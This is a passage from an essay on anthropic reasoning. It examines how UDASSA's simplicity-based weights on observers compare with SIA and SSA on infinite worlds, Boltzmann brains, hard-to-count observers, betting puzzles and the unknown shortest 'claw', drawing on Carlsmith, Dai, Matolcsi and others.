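Soul magnetism lets UDASSA handle the case that SIA can't, in which God creates a million Joes on heads and infinitely many on tails. Each extra digit doubles the number of rooms but divides the weight of each room by three.

| Digits in room number | Rooms | Weight of each | Weight together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| 3 | 4 to 7 | 1/27 | 4/27 |
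| 4 | 8 to 15 | 1/81 | 8/81 |
| k | 2^(k−1) rooms | 3^(−k) | 2^(k−1) × 3^(−k) |

Each total is two-thirds of the one above it, and together they add up to exactly 1, so infinitely many Joes have a finite weight. Carlsmith says only that the infinite world comes out a tiny bit ahead, but the size of the lead can be calculated from the table. The first million rooms have a weight of about 0.9997, compared with 1 for all the rooms, so the probability of tails is 1/(1 + 0.9997), or about 0.50008. You therefore start almost undecided and can learn from whatever you find, whereas SIA would make you permanently certain of tails. If you learn that the coin landed tails, you can also estimate which Joe you are, with about a 74 per cent chance that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

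You can also compare infinite worlds with each other. Suppose one world has a Joe in every room and another has Joes only in the even-numbered rooms. The even-numbered rooms have a combined weight of 1/3, so the numbered claw favours the full world by three to one. But if the claw counted Joes instead of rooms, extracting the first Joe, the second Joe and so on, the two worlds would tie. Once you know the claw, you get a definite answer, which SIA doesn't give you, but how reliable that answer is depends on the choice of claw.

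The same arithmetic limits how strongly the presumptuous philosopher can favour a world for having more observers. A world with a single Joe in room 1 has a weight of 1/3, and no world can have a weight above 1, so adding Joes can never give another world more than three times that weight. If we number the observers in Bostrom's two universes and use the same claw, the total weights differ by only about one part in a hundred trillion, so a philosopher who reasons this way has almost no preference between the universes and should let the physicists run their experiment.

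Carlsmith notes that anthropic theories other than UDASSA can also use unequal weights in infinite cases. A supporter of SIA, for example, could give the Joes weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In a 1999 exchange with Bostrom, Dai pointed out that you can't be equally likely to be each of infinitely many observers. Anyone who wants ordinary probabilities in an infinite universe therefore has to favour some observers over others. UDASSA adds a reason for choosing one particular set of weights, but that reason is only as strong as the case for the universal distribution and for the claw.

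### Finding yourself among the Boltzmann brains

If the universe lasts long enough after the stars burn out, Boltzmann brains with exactly your present experience may vastly outnumber the ordinary versions of you. Any rule that gives them all equal weight then implies that you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. One reply is that a Boltzmann brain would disintegrate almost immediately and you haven't, but a Boltzmann brain could have false memories of having survived.

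Some supporters of UDASSA hope that Boltzmann brains are too hard to find. You live on a planet fairly soon after the Big Bang, whereas a Boltzmann brain appears at no special time, after a wait so long that writing the date would take roughly as many digits as your brain has atoms. The calculation for the rooms shows why the number of Boltzmann brains doesn't make up for this. The infinitely many labels of more than k digits have a combined weight of (2/3)^k, which is negligible when k is that large. Carlsmith's analogy is a world with one copy of *Hamlet* on a pedestal and another in a library of all possible books. A program that prints *Hamlet* from this world probably took the copy on the pedestal, because "the book on the pedestal" is a much shorter instruction than any directions to the right shelf.

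In May 2026, a reader on LessWrong pointed out that the claw doesn't need to specify the date. It can find the ordinary you first and then search the later chaos for the first copy of you. This adds a constant number of symbols, however long the wait. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, the Boltzmann copy has about a millionth of your weight, which is small but far larger than (2/3)^k. You could still mostly ignore it when making decisions, since you can do very little for a Boltzmann brain.

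But reasonable machines can easily differ by 20 bits. On some machines, looking in the later chaos could be the default, and finding the ordinary you would take the extra symbols. The Boltzmann copy would then have more weight than you, and because its experience is exactly like yours, no observation could correct this. UDASSA removes the argument from sheer numbers, but whether the remaining probability that you are the Boltzmann copy is low depends on the machine.

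### Observers that are hard to count

Both SIA and SSA require counting observers, and sometimes it is unclear what to count. Dai (1999), in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, imagines a computer running a conscious program while a second computer copies the first one's state after every step. If consciousness depends on computation, the second computer adds none, because it only copies. If consciousness depends on information, the second computer doubles the amount of consciousness. Ordinary brains raise a similar question, because surgeons sometimes cut the bundle of nerves between the two halves of a patient's brain, and it is hard to say how much they would have to cut before there were two observers.

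UDASSA replaces the count with a sum of weights, where each system's weight depends on how short a program could extract a given experience from it. Dai had already noted in 1998 that this makes the theory less sensitive to what counts as an observer. Finney's 1999 message applies the idea to a vat of water. So many molecules collide in the vat that some selection of the collisions will match the firing of your neurons. But a program would need something like a full simulation of your brain to pick out the right collisions, so the vat adds almost nothing to the weight of your experience, and you don't have to decide whether the water is conscious.

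Rice also considers a harder case, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits to Andy Drucker. Suppose someone simulates your brain in encrypted form, without ever decrypting the data, and hides the only key in another galaxy. Without the key, the computation looks like meaningless shuffling. Rice reasons that a claw can still extract your experience, but it has to find both the computation and the key. If locating each takes the same amount of code, the claw is about twice as long as before, and the weight it contributes is roughly the square of what it would have been. Destroying the key wouldn't remove the experience, because the program could get the key from an earlier moment of the simulated world. It couldn't do this for a brick wall, because no key to the wall ever existed.

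Carlsmith grants that it is an advantage in principle not to have to say how many observers there are. He adds that the shortest claw might itself rely on some way of counting them, and he hasn't yet heard a strong reason to think that only a theory like UDASSA could handle such cases.

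## The costs: unequal weights for identical people, and verdicts no one can work out

The unequal weights that help UDASSA with infinitely many Joes also apply when there are only two. Suppose God wakes you once in room 1 and once in room 2, and you remember nothing in between. With Carlsmith's numbered claw, you are three times as likely to be in room 1, whose number is one binary digit shorter. Each time you wake, someone offers you a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2. If you care only about your present waking, the bet is worth 0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5, so you should accept. You reason the same way both times, so you win $30 in room 1, lose $70 in room 2, and end up $40 poorer every time God repeats the experiment.

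Carlsmith doesn't believe he would walk out and find himself in room 1 three times out of four. If God renumbered the doors 0 and 1 and left the people inside exactly as they were, the odds would become even, and the same bet would lose you $20 on average. On the usual view of the mind, experience arises from physical structure, and the two wakings have the same structure, so Carlsmith sees nothing that could make you more likely to be one than the other.

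Someone who cares about the joint total can turn the bet down while still being 75 per cent sure of being in room 1, because they can see that both wakings will decide alike. So the lost money shows how hard the 75 per cent is to believe, not that UDASSA is inconsistent.

Supporters can reply that door numbers are a caricature, and that the true claw would favour some people only slightly, which would matter only among absurdly large numbers of people. Carlsmith agrees that the example is a caricature, but points out that every extra symbol divides a weight by three and that telling many people apart takes many symbols. Supporters also can't use equal weights in finite worlds and unequal ones in infinite worlds, because they would then need to know whether the universe is infinite before comparing any two rooms.

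Milder weights also bring back the presumptuous philosopher. Suppose the weights stay level for the first 10^30 observers and then fall quickly. Bostrom's two theories imply 10^24 and 10^36 observers, so the second gets about a million times the weight of the first, and the philosopher again tells the physicists that their experiment is unnecessary. Weights that stayed level for only the first billion people would avoid this dilemma, because they would treat small groups fairly and still leave the philosopher almost neutral between the two theories. But Carlsmith knew of no claw that would produce such weights, and asked his readers for one.

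### Choosing a room at random

David Matolcsi, a mathematician by training, discussed a better reply in the first of two LessWrong posts in May 2026. In this version, a program specifies a probability distribution from which your observations are drawn, instead of having to print the observations themselves. "Choose evenly among these million rooms" is then a short hypothesis, and it gives every Joe one chance in a million, however long his room number is. Matolcsi wanted this change partly because the results of quantum experiments look random. If your observations had to come from a short program, you would have to suspect that a simple hidden rule produced those results.

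The change turns out to be no change at all, because random programs and weighted averages of distributions give the same collection of priors. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved this in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011), where earlier results had held only up to a constant factor. On a machine that can keep reading its input while it prints, you can see how it works. A program reads twenty more coin flips and treats them as a room number, which makes each of 2^20, or 1,048,576, rooms equally likely. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives the general guarantee:

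M(s) ≥ 2^(−K) × ρ(s).

Here ρ is any distribution that a program can approximate from below, and K is the length in bits of ρ's shortest description. The prior therefore never gives an outcome much less probability than a simple distribution would.

It can give an outcome much more, though. Suppose "take room 1" needs ten more bits than "choose evenly", so that it has 1/1,024 as much weight, and ignore all other hypotheses. With two rooms, your probability of being in room 1 is 513/1,025, or about 0.5005, and you decline Carlsmith's bet. With 1,048,576 rooms, your probability of being Joe 1 is 1/1,024, which is 1,025 times your probability of being any other particular Joe. If the two hypotheses are equally long, the probability of room 1 in the two-room case is 1/2 + 1/4, which is 75 per cent again. How much the even choice reduces the inequality depends on how many extra bits it takes to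 single someone out, and therefore on the machine. Matolcsi thinks the distribution-based version is clearly better, but accepts that easily described moments still count for far more than their number would suggest.

### What the weights measure

If the Joes are all alike, it is unclear what Joe 1 is supposed to have more of. Some supporters answer that it is reality, and that simple worlds and easily described moments exist to a greater degree than others, or have more "reality fluid". Matolcsi doubts that there is any such thing, because nobody could detect it. If the far side of your room had very little, you would notice nothing when you walked there. At most you could infer that your present moment probably has a lot, but that single data point would tell you hardly anything about how reality fluid is distributed.

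The reality reading also lets people make themselves more real. Suppose alien civilisations fill the universe, so that picking out yours takes a long program. If you build a golden obelisk bigger than anyone else's, a claw can find you by going to the biggest obelisk, and a party around it has far more weight than before. The aliens can do the same, so everyone ends up putting their resources into obelisks. Matolcsi chose obelisks as a joke, but expects civilisations that took UDASSA seriously to run a race about this silly, perhaps with enormous but easily described calculations. Agreements might slow the race, though some civilisations would cheat.

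In Matolcsi's other case, people live in a universe that is running out of usable energy. They write a program for a world in which they could live forever, and include copies of their minds. They can't run the program, and it is so long that the world it describes has almost no weight. So they print its text all over the galaxies. A short program can now simulate their universe, find the most common text in it and run that text, which gives the world they described more weight. If a world's weight is how real it is, they have made their immortal life more real by printing its description.

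The alternative is that the weights measure how much you care. Dai moved towards this view after rejecting UDASSA in September 2007, in messages that Dai later reposted as *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In Dai's example, a mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and will support your family if you guess correctly whether a ten-sided die has landed on 0. If it has, the scientist makes 90 more copies of you before you answer, and all the copies must answer alike. Over the ten possible rolls, 91 of the 100 copies of you exist where the die landed on 0, so the absolute self-selection assumption gives a 0 a probability of 0.91. Dai would still guess that the die didn't land on 0, because that guess is correct on nine rolls out of ten.

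Dai concluded that the weight of your observer-moment doesn't matter, only the weight of the outcomes your choice affects. A reader replied that 0.91 could still be the right thing to believe, since the family gets paid once however many copies guess correctly. That seems right, and it also explains why someone can decline the room bet while believing the 75 per cent figure. But it means that you can't decide what to do from UDASSA's probabilities alone.

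Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, also gave up on finding an objective prior, because the universal distribution depends on an arbitrary choice of machine and excludes everything uncomputable. Dai tried weighting sets by the length of their descriptions in a formal set theory, but then had to choose a set theory, and couldn't be sure that everything possible is a set. Dai argued that if nobody is sampling observer-moments, we don't need an objective measure to sample from, and the weights can be subjective. Scott Garrabrant's essay "Preferences without Existence" develops a similar idea, that we should stop asking which worlds exist and instead care about them in proportion to their mathematical simplicity.

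This makes soul magnetism less mysterious, since people can care about whatever they like, but Carlsmith thinks it makes the theory ethically worse. Joe 100's room number has seven digits, so Joe 100 counts for 1/729 as much as Joe 1, and someone with these weights might give Joe 1 a lollipop instead of saving Joe 100's arm. The preference is coherent, but it doesn't reduce Joe 100's suffering, and Carlsmith compares it to giving more weight to people with blond hair.

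In a 2022 essay on infinite ethics, Carlsmith considers a utilitarian who uses the same weights to add up everyone's wellbeing. The essay's weights don't work, because they halve with each extra digit while the number of rooms doubles, so their total is infinite. But his objections still hold with the three-symbol weights, which give rooms 1 to 3 a combined weight of 5/9 and all the other rooms together 4/9. If the people in rooms 1 to 3 are happy and everyone else in an infinite line of rooms is equally miserable, the world counts as good, with a score of 1/9. Moving four happy people from rooms 100–103 to rooms 1–4 makes their world's score 324 times higher, although nobody's life has improved.

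The weights don't guarantee a finite total. If wellbeing triples with each extra digit, every room contributes the same amount, and the sum is infinite again. Carlsmith suspects that insisting on a limit to how much pleasure a single moment can hold just avoids the question.

A reader of that essay defended weighting with a thought experiment. You toss a coin until it lands tails, and must choose between suffering if this takes more than 100 tosses and suffering if it takes fewer. Infinitely many of the possible outcomes take more than 100 tosses, yet you should obviously choose to suffer in those. An infinite number of bad cases can therefore matter less than a finite number. But only one of the coin's outcomes will happen, whereas everyone in Carlsmith's infinite line is actually miserable, so the analogy works only if you already accept that some of those people count for less.

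Matolcsi's second post, *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, keeps the care reading but doesn't base all the weights on simplicity. You divide your concern among many distributions over worlds and moments, and limit how much good each distribution can contribute. Mathematical simplicity gets only about 0.1 per cent of Matolcsi's initial concern, and some of the rest goes to worlds that are, for example, dramatic or beautiful. Our world looks so law-governed that Matolcsi still ends up acting mostly for the sake of simple worlds. Since you choose the weights, you can add a "no shenanigans" clause that gives no extra weight for obelisks or printed programs.

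Matolcsi also uses this approach to revise SIA. In one example, two theories each imply a million worlds, one for every possible value of a constant of nature. On the first theory all of them can support life, and on the second only one can, but the theory doesn't predict which. We measure our constant and get 343,551. SIA makes the second theory about a million times less probable than the first. With weights that Matolcsi admits are made up, the second theory's probability is about 8 per cent. If the second theory had predicted 343,551, SIA would still make the theories only equally probable, whereas Matolcsi would strongly favour the second. Matolcsi's answers are more sensible than SIA's, but they are weak evidence for the approach because Matolcsi is free to pick the weights that produce them.

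Elias Schmied, in *PSA* (August 2026), objects that what you expect to happen shouldn't depend entirely on your preferences, and doesn't find a simplicity prior much better. Schmied suggests instead using no weights and adding everything up with hyperreals, numbers for which infinity plus one is bigger than infinity. The idea comes from Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), which uses hyperreals to give exact infinite values to sums that have no finite total. A Joe in every room could then count for twice as much as a Joe in every even-numbered room.

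Schmied concedes that the answer depends on the order of addition. If you take the rooms in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, only a third of them are even. The only principled order might come from a universal machine, which would bring back something like the simplicity prior. The proposal also doesn't yet solve the problem of Boltzmann brains.

### Nobody knows the shortest claw

Most of these complaints are about claws that people invented so that they could calculate something. Carlsmith's other main objection is that nobody knows which claw is shortest, so nobody can tell what UDASSA implies. He illustrates this with "God's weird coin toss". On heads, God makes ten identical people in ten rooms. The doors are numbered with the first ten primes from left to right, and the people's hats get larger from right to left. A pigeon sits on every second hat singing a Britney Spears song,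 and each song is less popular than the last. On tails, God makes ninety such rooms, except that the pigeons have double-thick neurons made of gold.

SIA gives heads a probability of 10/100, or 1/10. SSA gives it 1/2, if only the people in the rooms belong to the reference class. With UDASSA, you need to know whether the shortest claw uses primes, hats, songs or something nobody has thought of. Carlsmith doesn't calculate an answer, but some of the possibilities are easy to work out. The table assumes that the programs for the two worlds are equally long and that the ninety doors are numbered with the first ninety primes.

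| How the claw finds you | Probability of heads |
|---|---|
| An address of the same length for everyone in either world | 0.10 |
| Position from the left, in binary | 0.44 |
| Prime number on the door, in binary | 0.48 |
| An even choice among the people in the world | 0.50 |

The last claw behaves like SSA and gives heads 1/2 in Sleeping Beauty. It is the even choice that repaired the room bet, so supporters who adopt that repair can't assume that UDASSA will still agree with SIA in every other case. The same problem affects Dai's die. A reader of *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* thought that Solomonoff induction gives the 0 a probability of only 0.1, not 0.91, because the program needs about 6.5 extra bits to specify which copy you are. On that view, Dai's example counts against the self-selection assumption but not against the universal distribution.

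Some supporters see an advantage in including all these sampling rules in one prior. The LessWrong index page calls UDASSA universal because its odds against any other sampling rule have a limit set only by that rule's complexity. If you start out favouring the wrong rule and it predicts badly, you can shift towards a better one. Carlsmith replies that you can get much the same benefit by dividing your credence between SIA and SSA.

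Christiano's argument about thick wires shows how easily someone can choose a claw without noticing. In his example, you are a simulation on a computer two atoms thick, which someone could split into two working computers, each one atom thick. If the thick computer counts for no more than one of the thin ones, splitting it doubles what matters, and it is hard to say when during the split this happens. Christiano argues that UDASSA avoids this problem because a separate description points to each layer of the thick computer, so it already counts twice and splitting it changes nothing.

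Dai asked whether Christiano would really be indifferent between moving to a thin computer and letting a coin toss decide whether to shut the simulation down. Carlsmith adds that you should apparently pay a lot to keep your wires from getting thinner, even though you could never notice the difference. He also asks why the claw should pick out atoms or points in space. A claw that picked out computers, or patterns of cause and effect, would find one thing in the thick computer, not two. A LessWrong reader described a claw that finds the computer once and then follows it through time. This claw needs hardly any extra code if the computer later loses a layer, so your weight barely changes.

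Another supporter, writing in 2023, disagreed with Christiano and thought that UDASSA gives no extra weight for thickness. Supporters disagree about the doomsday argument too. Finney came close to endorsing it in his prediction, but the 2023 writer argued that UDASSA defuses it, because in a galaxy with a thousand times as many people, each is about a thousand times harder to locate. Neither had derived the shortest claw, so neither could show that the other was wrong.

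You could accept this ignorance and guess the weights the prior would assign. With ten people in the heads world and no idea which of them the claw favours, you might as well treat them equally. That would also stop you from accepting the room bet. But you still wouldn't know how to compare ten people with ninety, and you can't treat everyone equally if there are infinitely many. You would have to guess the weights that were supposed to be UDASSA's advantage.

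Carlsmith considers whether being unable to work out the universal distribution's verdicts is any worse than having to approximate other ideals. When he estimates how much a negative Covid test should reassure him, he approximates the full Bayesian calculation, and his estimate works for the same reasons the full calculation does. He knows of no similar way to approximate the search for the shortest claw. Saying that many claws probably resemble SIA, while some resemble SSA, feels to him like making something up.

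Carlsmith also wonders why, if UDASSA is right, he isn't a quark. A claw that extracts a person's observations seems to need complicated ideas such as "observer" and "observation". The program already contains the laws of physics, so following a single particle ought to take far fewer symbols. You might therefore expect to observe whatever happens to some low-numbered quark. Supporters could say that, since we are observers, claws for observers must be shorter than they look. That sounds to Carlsmith like explaining away a failed prediction. But he isn't sure the puzzle counts against UDASSA in particular, because SIA and SSA also assume that you are an observer.
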